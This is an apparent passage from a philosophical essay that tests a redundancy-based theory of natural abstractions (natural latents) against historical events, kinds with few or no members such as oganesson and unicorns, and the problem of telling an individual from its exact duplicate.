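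The end-Cretaceous clay has a milder form of the problem. The distant sites all received dust from the same cloud, so strictly speaking, the natural latent over them describes the cloud, not the collision. But the cloud is strong evidence of the collision, since it is hard to see what else could have filled it with iridium and shocked quartz. The crater and the debris that flew directly from it to nearby places also provide evidence that did not pass through the cloud.

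The main difficulty with human history is that somebody who has read only copies of S still seems to be thinking about Caesar's death and not about a text. A defender could say that this reader's model includes more than chronicles. The killing also led to civil war, and Brutus, one of the killers, issued coins showing two daggers and the date. S doesn't account for everything that these varied records share. This is a good answer for Caesar, but it doesn't cover an event that survives in only one account and affected nothing else we know of. People can form a concept of that event too, probably because they know from other cases that such accounts usually describe something that happened. That knowledge comes from redundancy in texts and events in general, not in records of the event itself.

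### Events made of other events

So far the event itself has been fairly clear, and the difficulty has been recovering facts about it. With the French Revolution, it's also unclear what the event includes. It consists of many smaller events, such as riots, decrees, trials and battles, and somebody has to group them.

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, called this kind of grouping colligation, which means binding facts together under a concept. In one of his examples, Johannes Kepler bound together many separate observations of Mars with the idea of an elliptical orbit. In the twentieth century, W. H. Walsh applied the term to history, arguing that historians often make sense of an event by placing it in a larger whole. For example, they treat Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936 as one step in a wider policy of German self-assertion. Philosophers of history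 now use the term "colligatory concepts" for concepts of such wholes, including "the French Revolution".

Kepler's ellipse fits the redundancy criterion almost perfectly. A modest number of accurate observations determines the orbit, and a different set gives the same orbit. Once an astronomer knows the orbit and where Mars is on it, one observation doesn't help predict the errors in another.

The Revolution fits much less well because its parts caused one another. Louis XVI's attempt to flee in June 1791 destroyed much of the remaining trust in him, which helped bring about the republic of September 1792. The republic then tried and executed him. Knowing the general character of the Revolution wouldn't make these events independent, so a latent that met the mediation condition would have to include much of the story. But nobody could recover the story from one episode. The woman's changing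 traits raised the same difficulty, and here too a chain of overlaps seems to describe the case better than a single latent.

A chain doesn't determine where the French Revolution began and ended. One could instead look for a feature that many documents of the period share, but different features give different dates. France had no monarch from 1792 to 1804. Officials used the new republican calendar from late 1793 until the end of 1805. The abolition of noble privileges began in August 1789, and the old system never fully returned. The clustering procedure that might find the edge of the Moon would probably find a core in the early 1790s, but the outer limits of the Revolution would depend on which features the procedure used.

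### Whether historians find such events or make them

Realists about colligatory concepts hold that historians discover wholes that were already there. Their best argument is that evidence can show a grouping to be wrong. Cleland describes how palaeontologists first believed there was a single, prolonged extinction at the end of the Permian, about 250 million years ago. Better dating and a more complete fossil record then revealed two separate collapses roughly 10 million years apart. If the scientists had invented the unity of the event, it's hard to see how fossils could have shown that they were wrong.

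Some human events also have fairly sharp boundaries. Fighting on the Western Front stopped at eleven in the morning on 11 November 1918, and the diaries of units on both sides would show the change. Many parts of the situation changed together, so an observer could recover the boundary from almost any of them. The ceasefire meets the redundancy criterion about as well as a historical event could.

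Constructivists hold that the historian supplies the unity. Louis Mink, for example, argued that events are abstractions from narratives, not the raw material for them. Arthur Danto gives one of the strongest examples on this side. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody alive then could have known this, because the description depends on what happened later. Even a complete set of records made at the time would not have contained it.

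Historians can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about when an event began or ended. Some end the French Revolution with the fall of Robespierre in 1794, and many others with Napoleon's coup in 1799. François Furet's history of it runs from 1770 to 1880, on the grounds that its central conflicts were settled only when France had a stable republic. These historians differ about which conflicts matter most, and it's hard to see how redundancy could decide that.

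Danto's example is less damaging to the criterion than it first appears. Later events are also parts of the war, and someone looking back from 1648 could find information that its many campaigns shared. The disagreement over the Revolution is more serious, since everyone who disagrees is already looking back. A realist can reply that the choice is still limited. No historian counts the Hundred Years War as part of the French Revolution, because learning about one helps so little in predicting the details of the other. The criterion can plausibly explain such limits, as well as the core that nearly every account includes. The constructivist seems to have the better case about the exact beginning and end.

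Agreement among textbooks doesn't change this, because textbook authors read other textbooks. If ten textbooks all date the Revolution from 1789 to 1799, its boundaries may seem highly redundant, but the latent over those books may be only a convention that their authors copied.

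## Kinds with few members, one member or none

In an early discussion of his ideas, Wentworth imagined that something had destroyed the Earth and left a single tree. He judged that the tree's genetic sequence would not be a natural abstraction, because much of it would predict nothing far away. A treelike DNA sequence could have been one while there were still many genetically similar trees.

On this view, the status of the sequence can change without any change in the tree. That sounds odd, but it follows from a theory in which abstractions consist of information about other parts of the world.

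### The last tree

Every living cell of the last tree still carries nearly the whole DNA sequence. If the tree is an oak, that is about 750 million letters, each carrying up to 2 bits. A botanist with one leaf could work out the sequence in a root tip twenty metres away. Wentworth accepts this kind of redundancy elsewhere, when he describes the details of one cat's genome as a latent over that cat's cells, although they matter in a much smaller region than the features cats share.

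The two verdicts are compatible because they assume different choices of parts. If the parts are widely separated regions of space, the whole tree lies inside one of them, and nobody could recover its sequence from any other region. If the parts are cells, the sequence is very close to a natural latent. If the parts are whole trees, there is only one part, so the conditions can't single out any latent.

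None of these choices produces a concept of oaks. As with the hundred looks at Fido, sequencing more cells wouldn't separate what all oaks had in common from what was peculiar to this tree.

But a survivor who remembered the forests would still have the concept, because the earlier trees are parts of her model even if they no longer exist. People have a concept of the dodo for much the same reason, since drawings, descriptions and bones remain of the birds that sailors saw in the seventeenth century. So whether a kind is rare in the relevant sense depends more on how many members, past or present, have left information that somebody can still get than on how many are alive today.

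### Three flips and five hundred

The criterion weakens gradually between a single tree and a forest. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent, even to a good approximation, because two flips are too little data to identify the bias.

Three flips of a coin with unknown bias don't have such a latent either. Under strong redundancy, the first flip alone must determine the latent. A flip has only two outcomes, so the latent must either be equivalent to the result of that flip or carry no information. The result of the first flip fails because the other two flips don't reveal it. The empty latent fails because the flips share some information about the bias, which makes a third head more likely after two heads.

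With 1,000 flips, as with the die rolls, the bias is approximately a natural latent over the first 500 and the second 500. To put numbers on this, suppose that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, which gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.29. After n flips, the typical standard deviation is

1/√(6(n + 2)).

The last column below shows how much uncertainty remains, after seeing one set of flips, about whether at least half the flips in another set of the same size came up heads. Before seeing any flips, that uncertainty is about 1 bit.

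| Flips in each set | Standard deviation of the bias after one set | Uncertainty about the other set's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.92 bits |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.77 bits |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 bits |

The approximation improves gradually as the number of flips grows, and there is no threshold at which the latent appears. Three flips give a much worse approximation than 1,000. The same is true of a rare kind, for any trait that varies among its members. A zoologist who examines three animals may learn thousands of facts, but for a trait that only some members have, she has only three observations, like three flips of a coin.

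Interstellar objects are a real example. They enter the solar system from outside, moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold them. The first three confirmed were 'Oumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and ATLAS in July 2025. 'Oumuamua showed no visible gas or dust, while the other two were clearly comets. An astronomer who knew only 'Oumuamua would have guessed that such objects usually have no visible gas or dust, and one who knew only the other two would have guessed that they are usually comets. So for this trait, the three objects fail even the weak redundancy condition.

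Their speeds before the Sun began to pull them in were about 26, 32 and 58 km/s. The average is 39 km/s, but it falls to 29 without the third object and rises to 45 without the first.

The exact average would be a bad candidate for the latent even if it were more stable. Anyone who knew it and two of the speeds could calculate the third, so mediation fails. Wentworth and Lorell similarly point out that the exact frequencies in a series of die rolls are not a natural latent, because together with all but one of the rolls they determine the missing one. The latent has to be an estimate of the die's bias that remains slightly uncertain. The uncertainty needed is tiny for thousands of rolls, but for three interstellar objects the standard error of the average is about 10 km/s, which removes most of the information the average seemed to provide.

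### Finitely many windows

Rare kinds would be a much bigger problem for redundancy-based abstraction if the mathematics required a kind to have infinitely many members. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, raised this objection in a review of Wentworth's early work.

The theorem he examined concerned a list of variables X1, X2 and so on. One resamples them one at a time until the distribution settles down, and F is all the information that survives. According to the theorem, once F is known, the information that anything else about the system shares with variables further and further along the list approaches zero.

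Soares proposed a counterexample in which the same variable repeated. Wentworth replied that the variables must not repeat, so there must be infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite example in which the shared information was not the limit of the shared information in larger and larger finite systems. The theorem could therefore be true of an infinite system and still be no guide to a large finite one. Soares had hoped to learn something about the concept of a window, and he protested, "There are only finitely many windows!" He considered the flaw fatal to the theorem as it stood, though he thought somebody could plausibly repair it.

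Another of Wentworth's early definitions has the same problem in a more obvious form. It kept only the information that would survive the loss of any finite set of parts. The world's windows are a finite set, so taken literally, the definition leaves the concept of a window with no content.

The later theorems answer the objection as Soares stated it. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they said that handling approximation had been a major missing piece, and their results apply to finite systems. The 2025 theorems have explicit error bounds and need only two parts, so two windows would be enough for them to apply.

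The result may not be informative, though. In the coin example, the theorem guarantees that once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about one set's majority is at most twice the figure in the last column of the table. For sets of 500 flips, this limit is about 0.16 bits, which is useful. For single flips, it is 1.84 bits, which rules nothing out because the result of a flip contains at most 1 bit. The usual way to lower the limit is to put members into large groups, but a rare kind has too few members for that.

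The theory doesn't set a minimum number of members either. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that resampling one variable at a time preserves information that just two variables contain. They suspect that this condition is too loose, and that in practice we want information that many variables contain. Under the loose condition, any feature that two known members share by accident could count as part of the concept of their kind.

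### Members that nobody has found

Even a kind with one known member can have the two parts these theorems need, because the definitions don't require anyone to have observed the parts. A biologist with a single specimen can include one variable for it and another for the next specimen somebody finds, and then ask what the two share.

A kind with one known member is different from a kind with only one member. Botanists who find a single tree of an unfamiliar species can reasonably expect that there are, or have been, others. If a single oak were the last on a destroyed Earth, there would be no other oaks to find, although somebody might grow more from its acorns.

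The biologist also needs a probability distribution over the two specimens together, which she can't get from the one in front of her. She might get it from a wider kind, from knowing that members of this sort of kind hardly differ from one another, or from a theory or description.

### Borrowing from a wider kind

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out a problem with the concept of a tree. Firs share many features that acacias lack. If the latent over individual trees leaves out these features, one fir still helps predict another, so mediation fails. If the latent includes them, nobody can recover it from an acacia, so redundancy fails. The individual trees therefore have no natural latent.

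The commenter's solution was to work in steps. One would first find a latent over the firs, another over the acacias and another over the elms. These latents would then become the parts, and the concept of a tree would be the latent over them. Repeating the step with grasses, ferns and mosses would give the concept of a plant. Large mixed samples of trees, like the random sets of dogs, might also have a natural latent, but this wouldn't by itself sort the trees into levels.

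Having levels helps with rare kinds because most of a rare kind's concept can come from the more general kinds above it. A botanist who finds one tree of a new species already expects the next one to have roots, wood and leaves, and to carry the same genome in nearly all its cells.

Something like this probably also explains how children learn words so quickly. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies need only a handful of examples to learn a new word, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying its possible meanings before they hear it. For example, a one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures. An arbitrary rule for which of them show a dog would need a separate yes or no for each.

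Learning a kind's name from a few examples isn't quite the same as learning the kind from one member. A toddler who learns "dog" from three examples may have already seen dozens of dogs without knowing what to call them. Nobody has had such earlier exposure to a newly discovered species.

Another commenter's explanation fits the new species better. By the time a child learns "dog", she already knows about animals, heads, eyes and legs, so she only needs to notice a few differences from other mammals, such as size, fur and ear shape. The commenter doubted that anyone could name even 500 attributes a person must notice to learn a new mammal. If that is roughly right, one good look at a specimen could show most of those attributes for that animal.

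The learner still needs to know which of these attributes the other members will share. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how she could learn this from other kinds. An overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term, is a belief about what kinds of a certain sort are generally like. In Goodman's example, somebody opens many bags of marbles and finds that each bag holds marbles of a single colour. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, she will expect the rest to be black.

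In the version of their model with two colours, the probability that the next marble from the new bag is also black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1),

where β is the share of black marbles across all bags. The value of α is small if each bag tends to contain only one colour, and large if most bags contain a similar mixture. Suppose that half of all marbles are black. If α is 0.1, one black marble makes the next one black with a probability of about 95%. If α is 10, the probability is only about 55%. The learner estimates α from the bags she has already opened.

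The same approach works for words. The model learned from two objects in each of four categories that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape but can differ in colour and texture. It could then generalise correctly from a single object in a new category.

This result favors the redundancy criterion, because any large collection of bags gives nearly the same estimate of α. That makes α redundant across bags, even though the new bag has yielded only one marble. The result also helps explain how someone who has met one dog could know which of its features to expect in the next. She would have learned from cats and horses that the number of legs rarely varies within a species and that size varies more.

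However, generalizing from a wider kind can mislead. George Shaw described the platypus in 1799 from a dried specimen so strange that he suspected a hoax. It had fur, and the furry animals that European naturalists knew gave birth to live young. Naturalists argued about whether the platypus laid eggs until William Caldwell confirmed in 1884 that it did. Inferring a kind's features from related kinds works worst for the features that distinguish it from them, which are often why people need a separate concept.

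### One sample of a new element

People seem to take account of how much a kind varies when they generalise from one example. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and finding a sample of a new element that burned with a green flame, or meeting an obese man from an unfamiliar tribe. The students then estimated what percentage of all samples of the element, or of all men in the tribe, would be the same. Other versions of the questions gave three or twenty examples instead of one.

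One sample of the element was enough for the students to expect nearly all of it to burn green, and larger samples made little difference. One obese man did not lead them to expect that most of the tribe was obese, but twenty obese men raised their estimates considerably. The students were much more willing to generalise about the tribe's skin colour than about its weight. Many of them explained their answers by referring to how much such things vary.

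The students treated the element much as Millikan treats pure ice. But they had never seen the imaginary element before, so their confidence must have come from a wider kind, the elements they already knew.

Oganesson, the element with 118 protons, is an extreme case. A team at Dubna in Russia, working with American colleagues, first produced it in 2002, and physicists have detected only five or six atoms. A typical one decays in less than a thousandth of a second, so at most moments there is probably no oganesson on Earth. Physicists can still treat the few atoms they have detected as representative, because atoms of the same isotope in the same state are exactly alike.

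Five or six short-lived atoms are far too few for ordinary chemistry, so chemists infer nearly everything else they believe about oganesson from what they know about other atoms. Its column in the periodic table contains the noble gases, such as neon and argon, which suggests that it would be an unreactive gas. But calculations that allow for the very high speeds of its electrons suggest that it would be a solid at room temperature, and more reactive than its neighbours. The first prediction draws on a wider kind, the noble gases, and what its known members have in common. The second draws on a still wider kind, atoms in general, and laws that physicists have tested on atoms of all sorts. The laws are probably the better guide, but the redundancy criterion by itself doesn't determine which wider kind to trust.

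Biologists who misjudge how much a species varies can name a new species that doesn't exist. In 1929, a collector obtained a nightjar in western China. The ornithologist Charles Vaurie decided in 1960 that it was different enough from other nightjars to be a new species, which became known as Vaurie's nightjar. Nobody ever found another. In 2020, researchers who had analysed the specimen's DNA reported that it belonged to a common species, the European nightjar. Vaurie had to judge how much nightjars of one species differ, and this bird, perhaps because it was young, differed from the average more than he had allowed for.

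Vaurie's nightjar was a kind with one known member for sixty years, and it now seems to have none. Ornithologists can still say what they used to believe about it, so the concept still exists without its only example.

### Putting a concept together

A kind that has never had any members raises the same problem more sharply. Nobody has yet made element 119, but chemists have a clear concept of it. They can form it without instances, from the concepts of an atom, a proton and a number.

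Chemists can also predict how element 119 would behave. It belongs below francium in the periodic table, in the column of soft metals that react violently with water. The trend down the column suggests that it would be the most reactive of these metals, but calculations suggest that it would be closer to potassium or rubidium. Chemists could treat possible atoms of element 119 as parts and assign probabilities to their properties. Those probabilities would all come from theory, which is supported by evidence from other elements. Redundancy therefore supports the ingredients of the concept, but it can't have picked out their combination from instances of element 119.

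Unicorns are a less tidy case because there are plenty of pictures of them. In the *Lady and the Unicorn* tapestries, from around 1500, the unicorn has a goat's beard and cloven hooves. Other pictures from the period also show these features, which can't be derived from the description "a horse with one horn". The features are redundant across pictures because artists copied one another, so the latent over the pictures is a convention rather than an animal, as with chronicles that all depend on one source.

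This convention explains only part of the concept, because people also assume that a unicorn would have a heart, bones and parents, which hardly any of the pictures show. They must get these assumptions from their concepts of horses and of animals in general, so this concept too combines material from several sources.

The two empty kinds differ in how fully their descriptions determine what would belong to them. If physicists make an atom with 119 protons, it will be element 119, whatever else is true of it. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that fossils of animals matching everything in the unicorn legend would not show that there had been unicorns, because the legend might have no connection with those animals. He also argued that the legend contains too little about the inner structure of unicorns to determine which possible species they would be. Still, many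 people would probably call the fossils unicorns. If Kripke is right, a description can be enough for a concept but not enough to determine what would belong to it.

The other rare kinds depend on composition to different degrees:

| Kind | Known members | Where the rest of the concept comes from | Does it need composition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar objects | Three by July 2025 | Comets, asteroids and the theory of orbits | Yes, to define what counts as one |
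| Oganesson | Five or six atoms | Other elements and atomic theory | Yes, to define it and to predict its chemistry |
| A species with one specimen | One | Related species | Only to form the idea of "the species this animal belongs to" |
| Element 119 | None | Other elements and atomic theory | Yes, entirely |
| Unicorns | None | Horses, horns and pictures | Yes, apart from details that artists copied |

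Until recently, interstellar objects and oganesson were like element 119, kinds with no known members. Astronomers had expected for decades that comets from other stars would pass through the solar system, because young planetary systems throw out so much material. When they saw 'Oumuamua moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it, they already had a concept to apply to it. The first known members of a kind can therefore add to a concept that people had already formed.

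### What a theory of composition would need

Natural latents can at least explain how people share composed concepts. Suppose Alice has a natural latent for horses and another for horns, and Bob's models meet the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. Alice can then work out each of her latents from Bob's, and therefore anything she calculates from the two together. If ε1 bits of uncertainty remain about her first latent and ε2 about her second, at most ε1 + ε2 bits remain about the combination. Alice and Bob can therefore talk about unicorns without having seen one, as long as they combine the latents in the same way.

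The same guarantee would cover a horse with seventeen tails, but people have no standing concept of one. The redundancy criterion permits combinations that nobody uses, as it did with the weighted sums of a gear's speed and temperature, so it doesn't explain why the unicorn has a name and this horse doesn't. People may have a concept of element 119 because atomic theory assigns a place to every whole number of protons, at least up to some limit. Their concept of a unicorn seems to come from the history of a story.

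Wentworth and Lorell have a plan for concepts that involve several latents, but they have not published a worked account. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the natural latent conditions are a fairly low-level tool, and everyday concepts such as cars, trees, rolling and orangeness will probably be more complicated structures, built from a few latents that satisfy different conditions. The hope is to prove that two minds' versions of these structures must also match.

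Such an account would need rules for combining latents, and the obvious rules don't work. A standard example in the study of concepts is the pet fish. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is grey and lives in the sea, but a typical pet fish is small, brightly coloured and lives in a bowl. Merging what pets have in common with what fish have in common would give the wrong description. That mistake is easy to correct by looking at actual pet fish, but a prediction about a kind with no members can only be as good as the rule for combining the latents and the theory behind it.

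## Telling an individual from its exact duplicate

Any atom with 119 protons would be an atom of element 119, wherever it came from. Concepts of individuals don't work like this. If somebody built a perfect copy of the Moon and put it in orbit around another planet, the copy wouldn't be the Moon.

An individual's profile is the set of qualities that an exact duplicate would share. The Moon's profile includes its shape, craters, mass and composition. Its identity is which object it is, and a duplicate would not share that. Most of the latents discussed so far, such as a chair's shape and a tree's DNA sequence, belong to a profile.

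*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* makes the problem easy to see, because it presents the theory with a spreadsheet. Each row is one sample and each column is one feature, and which latents are natural depends only on the probability distribution over the columns. If each row described one object, two exact duplicates would produce identical rows, and swapping the rows would change nothing. This suggests an argument that the redundancy criterion never yields a concept of a particular thing:

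1. The natural latents over an object's parts depend only on the features of those parts and on how probable the features are.
2. An object and its exact duplicate have parts with the same features.
3. So each of these latents has the same value for both objects.
4. The concept of the Moon applies to the Moon but not to its duplicate.
5. So the concept of the Moon is not a function of these latents. At most they yield the concept of a type, "moon exactly like this one", which happens to have one member.

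Two latents can have the same value and still be two latents, just as two thermometers can both show 20°C. A model of both moons would therefore contain a separate shape variable for each. But a latent is defined over particular parts, so the observer must already have sorted the rocks into two moons. If the moons are exact duplicates, the observer can't sort the rocks by their qualities.

The weak point is the second premise, which is true only of intrinsic features. If the spreadsheet also had a column for position, the two moons would differ in that column.

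### Two cloned cats

In 2001, researchers in Texas cloned a calico cat called Rainbow. Memorial University's *Rainbow & "cc", the world's first cloned cat* reports that an analysis of seven variable stretches of DNA confirmed that the kitten, cc, was a clone, but the two cats didn't look alike. The gene for orange or black fur is on the X chromosome, and early in a female's development each cell that will produce pigment switches off one of its two X chromosomes. The pattern of a calico's coat therefore depends partly on chance, and cc had no orange fur.

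Suppose a better method removed every difference of this sort. A cell from Rainbow's ear would then reveal the genome in cc's tail just as accurately as the genome in her own. If a biologist mixed cells from both cats, the genome would be very close to a natural latent over the whole mixture, but it would not show that the cells came from two animals.

Position separates Rainbow from cc. Suppose each cat is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, wherever the other is. Locating a cell of Rainbow's ear then gives 3 bits of information about which room her tail is in and 0 bits about which room cc's tail is in. A clustering procedure that used position would quickly find two cats. If both were asleep in one basket, it might not separate them until one got up and about half of the cells moved away together.

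Position and motion don't always distinguish one animal from another. Before cc was born, she went everywhere her surrogate mother, Allie, went. Motion would have grouped the two together, but their genomes distinguished them. Finding an animal's boundary therefore seems to require several kinds of redundancy, and different kinds are needed in different cases.

A person can know where two identical cats are without knowing which is which. Someone who sees one in the kitchen and the other in the hall can tell that there are two, but not which of them was in the kitchen yesterday.

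### Children and copying machines

People do seem to care whether they have the original or a duplicate. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed children a machine that could supposedly copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy.

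The children were between three and six years old. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the children simply distrusted the machine. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its copy. If the experimenters said that the goblet was special because it was silver, the children thought the copy was worth just as much. If they said that it had once belonged to the Queen, the children valued the original more. So the children apparently accepted that the machine could copy the silver, but not the goblet's connection to the Queen.

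It is less clear that children regard a copy of a living thing as exact. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind? (2012)*, five- and six-year-olds saw the machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. They were less likely to think that the second hamster had the first one's memories than that it had the first one's physical traits, so for them the two hamsters would have had different properties. A child who half believes that a teddy bear has feelings might likewise refuse a copy because it would lack those feelings, which would make the refusal weaker evidence that the child cares about the bear's identity.

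In *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, Gelman and Echelbarger (2019) describe an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds drew a picture while a Winnie-the-Pooh doll was in the room. The experimenters then brought in a second doll with the same name and appearance. The children said that the second doll didn't know what they had drawn, so they were tracking where each doll had been rather than relying on its name or appearance.

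Adults make similar distinctions. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that made exact copies. Each person considered one object, which was a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated the price of the original and of the copy, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the averages of these three measures on a scale from 0 to 100:

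| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Every gap was statistically significant except the Indian respondents' gap for the sweater. When the researchers repeated the study with 609 people, asking only about price and replacing Kennedy with the respondent's favourite living celebrity, that gap was significant too.

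These are ratings of value, and someone could value an original more for reasons that have little to do with identity, such as expecting other buyers to value it more. The results also don't distinguish an interest in this particular rock from an interest in rocks that have been on the Moon. Someone who wanted any rock from the Moon would rate the copy lower, but would swap the original for another lunar sample. The child who wants her own blanket back is better evidence, because there is no obvious type of blanket she would accept instead.

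Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports a more direct study of how people judge identity. In the first experiment, 37 undergraduates read about a student who makes an artwork or a tool. Either he or someone else then makes an exact duplicate, and the original doesn't survive. The undergraduates were less likely to see the duplicate as continuing the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, and more likely to do so if the artist had made the duplicate himself. The sample was small, but the result suggests that whether people consider a duplicate the same object depends partly on what kind of object it is.

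### Following the path

All this evidence suits a defender of the redundancy criterion fairly well, because people seem to care about where an object has been. The defender can concede that an object's identity is not part of its profile and say it lies in the object's continuous path through space and time. The Moon and its copy have different paths, even if all their rocks match.

We seem to start relying on paths very early in life. Xu's *Infants' metaphysics* cites considerable evidence that infants as young as four months use information about where things are, and when, to represent individual objects.

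An object's surroundings also record its path redundantly. Sunlight carries away many copies of a dust grain's location. Its location at one moment isn't enough to distinguish it from an identical grain, but a continuous series of locations could show that no other grain had taken its place.

Suppose the Queen's goblet is on the left of a table and a perfect copy is on the right. Ten cameras film the table while someone moves the goblets around. Anyone who knows how they started can work out from any one recording where the Queen's goblet is now. Once the goblets' paths are known, one recording adds little to predictions of what another shows. The paths are therefore approximately a natural latent over the recordings, and they determine which goblet is the Queen's, which nobody could learn by examining the goblets.

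This answers the argument about duplicates, as long as the parts can include records outside the object. But a continuous path isn't enough for identity. In Xu's example, a car goes through a crusher. The metal follows an unbroken path, but we say that at some point the car has gone and a lump of metal and plastic has replaced it. So the concept of this car must combine a path with the general concept of a car, which limits how much the car can change and still be a car.

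### When the records are gone

The test is harder if nobody can recover the path. Suppose the two goblets go into a closed box and a machine tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Nobody sees the result, and someone then wipes the recordings and melts down the box and the machine. Before the toss, each recording gave a full bit of information about which goblet was the Queen's, but now nothing that anybody could examine gives any.

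Most people would presumably still say that one of these goblets belonged to the Queen and the other didn't. If the redundancy criterion requires information that can still be recovered, it can't explain what they mean. So either this version of the criterion is wrong, or there is no fact about which goblet was hers.

Physics gives a reason to reject such judgements. Suppose two photons in thermal equilibrium can each be in either of two states with the same energy. They have three equally likely arrangements, because swapping the photons doesn't produce a new one, so they are in the same state two-thirds of the time. Someone who insisted that there must be a fact about which photon was which would count four arrangements, as if the photons were goblets, and wrongly conclude that they are in the same state half the time. In 1924, the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose showed that treating swapped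 photons as the same arrangement leads to the correct law for the light that a hot object gives off.

The goblets differ from the photons, however, because they left traces of their positions in the air and the walls of the box while the machine was moving them. Those traces then became hopelessly scrambled. If two perfect duplicates could change places without leaving even a momentary trace of their paths, quantum mechanics would give us much less reason to think that one particular goblet had gone to the left. Ordinary objects are never close to being that isolated.

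So the judgement about the goblets is probably right, and it counts against any version of the criterion that requires the information to be available now. A more modest version can still be defended. People learn that objects have continuous paths from a vast number of cases in which the path is easy to follow. Their model of objects then includes a path for every object, even for goblets whose paths nobody will ever know. The parts can also include records that no longer exist, just as the concept of an oak can depend on trees that have died. The drawback is that redundancy then explains why people have the idea of a path, but which goblet is the Queen's depends on what happened in the box.

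### Two iron spheres

Even paths can't distinguish the two objects in an example that the philosopher Max Black published in 1952. He imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres of pure iron, each a mile across. Each sphere is the same distance from a sphere just like itself, and we can suppose that neither has ever moved. Black was challenging the principle that things with all their properties in common must be the same thing, since these two spheres seem to share every property.

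The redundancy criterion can handle much of this. A model of Black's universe could include the number of spheres, what they are made of and how far apart they are, but any concept it included of one sphere would fit the other equally well.

This is less of a problem for the criterion than the goblets are, because people can't form a concept of just one of the spheres either. Black wrote his paper as a dialogue, and when one speaker proposes to call one of the spheres "a", the other asks which one he means, a question that has no answer. A visitor could pick out the sphere on her left, but her presence would break the symmetry of Black's universe. So the example shows that two things can exist without differing in profile or path, but it doesn't provide a human concept that the theory fails to explain.

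### A second copy of everything

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) notes that, for all we know, some distant region of our universe exactly duplicates this one, with its own Moon, astronomers and archives. Any description in general terms that fits our Moon, even a complete account of its path around its planet, would also fit the other Moon.

This case also shows a limit of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation. Suppose Alice lives here and Bob lives in the duplicate region. Their latents match perfectly, so Alice could work out the value of any of hers from his. But when they think about the Moon, Alice is thinking about ours and Bob about the one in his region. Matching latents guarantee that two people have the same profile in mind, but having the same object in mind requires some further connection.

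Strawson answers that we don't pick things out by general descriptions alone. A person can point to something nearby and identify distant things by their relation to it. Alice's Moon is the one that orbits the planet she is standing on. It doesn't matter how many similar planets there are elsewhere, because she is standing on only one.

### "I", "here" and "now"

This makes a concept of a particular thing depend on concepts such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on the thinker's own position. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He already believed that somebody was making a mess, but he lacked the thought "I am making a mess". Another description of the shopper wouldn't have given him that thought unless he had recognised himself in it.

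The rules for words like "I" fit the redundancy criterion well. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and a child could learn this from almost any group of speakers. But the rule is the same for everyone, so it doesn't determine on its own whom a particular use of "I" refers to, which also depends on who is speaking.

Wentworth's "God's eye" model therefore has no place for concepts like "me" and "here". It could describe every shopper in the supermarket and still not specify which of them is me. A model built from one agent's point of view would have a natural place for "here", since everything that reaches the agent's senses arrives at one location. But "here" would then be part of how the agent is connected to the world, not information recovered from many parts of it.

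### Names that outlive their descriptions

Most people have never been near Kurt Gödel, so they can't pick him out by pointing. They know his name and perhaps one fact about him, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had really found the proof, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and published it. The only description these people have would then fit Schmidt. But Kripke argued that when they said Gödel found the proof, they would still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him.

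Kripke thought that a name could still refer to its bearer even if nothing people said about the bearer was true. For example, the biblical story of Jonah might be a legend about a real prophet who did none of the things in it. On his account, the name would still refer to that prophet because somebody once gave it to him and each speaker since has picked it up from an earlier one.

A name is highly redundant, since any of its users could supply it. But if everything people say about Jonah is false, the latent over what they say is the legend. As with the chronicles that all copied one source, the agreement is evidence of a shared story, not necessarily of what happened. Like the goblet's continuous path, the chain of speakers can connect the name to one man even if nobody can now trace it and it carries no accurate information about what he was like.

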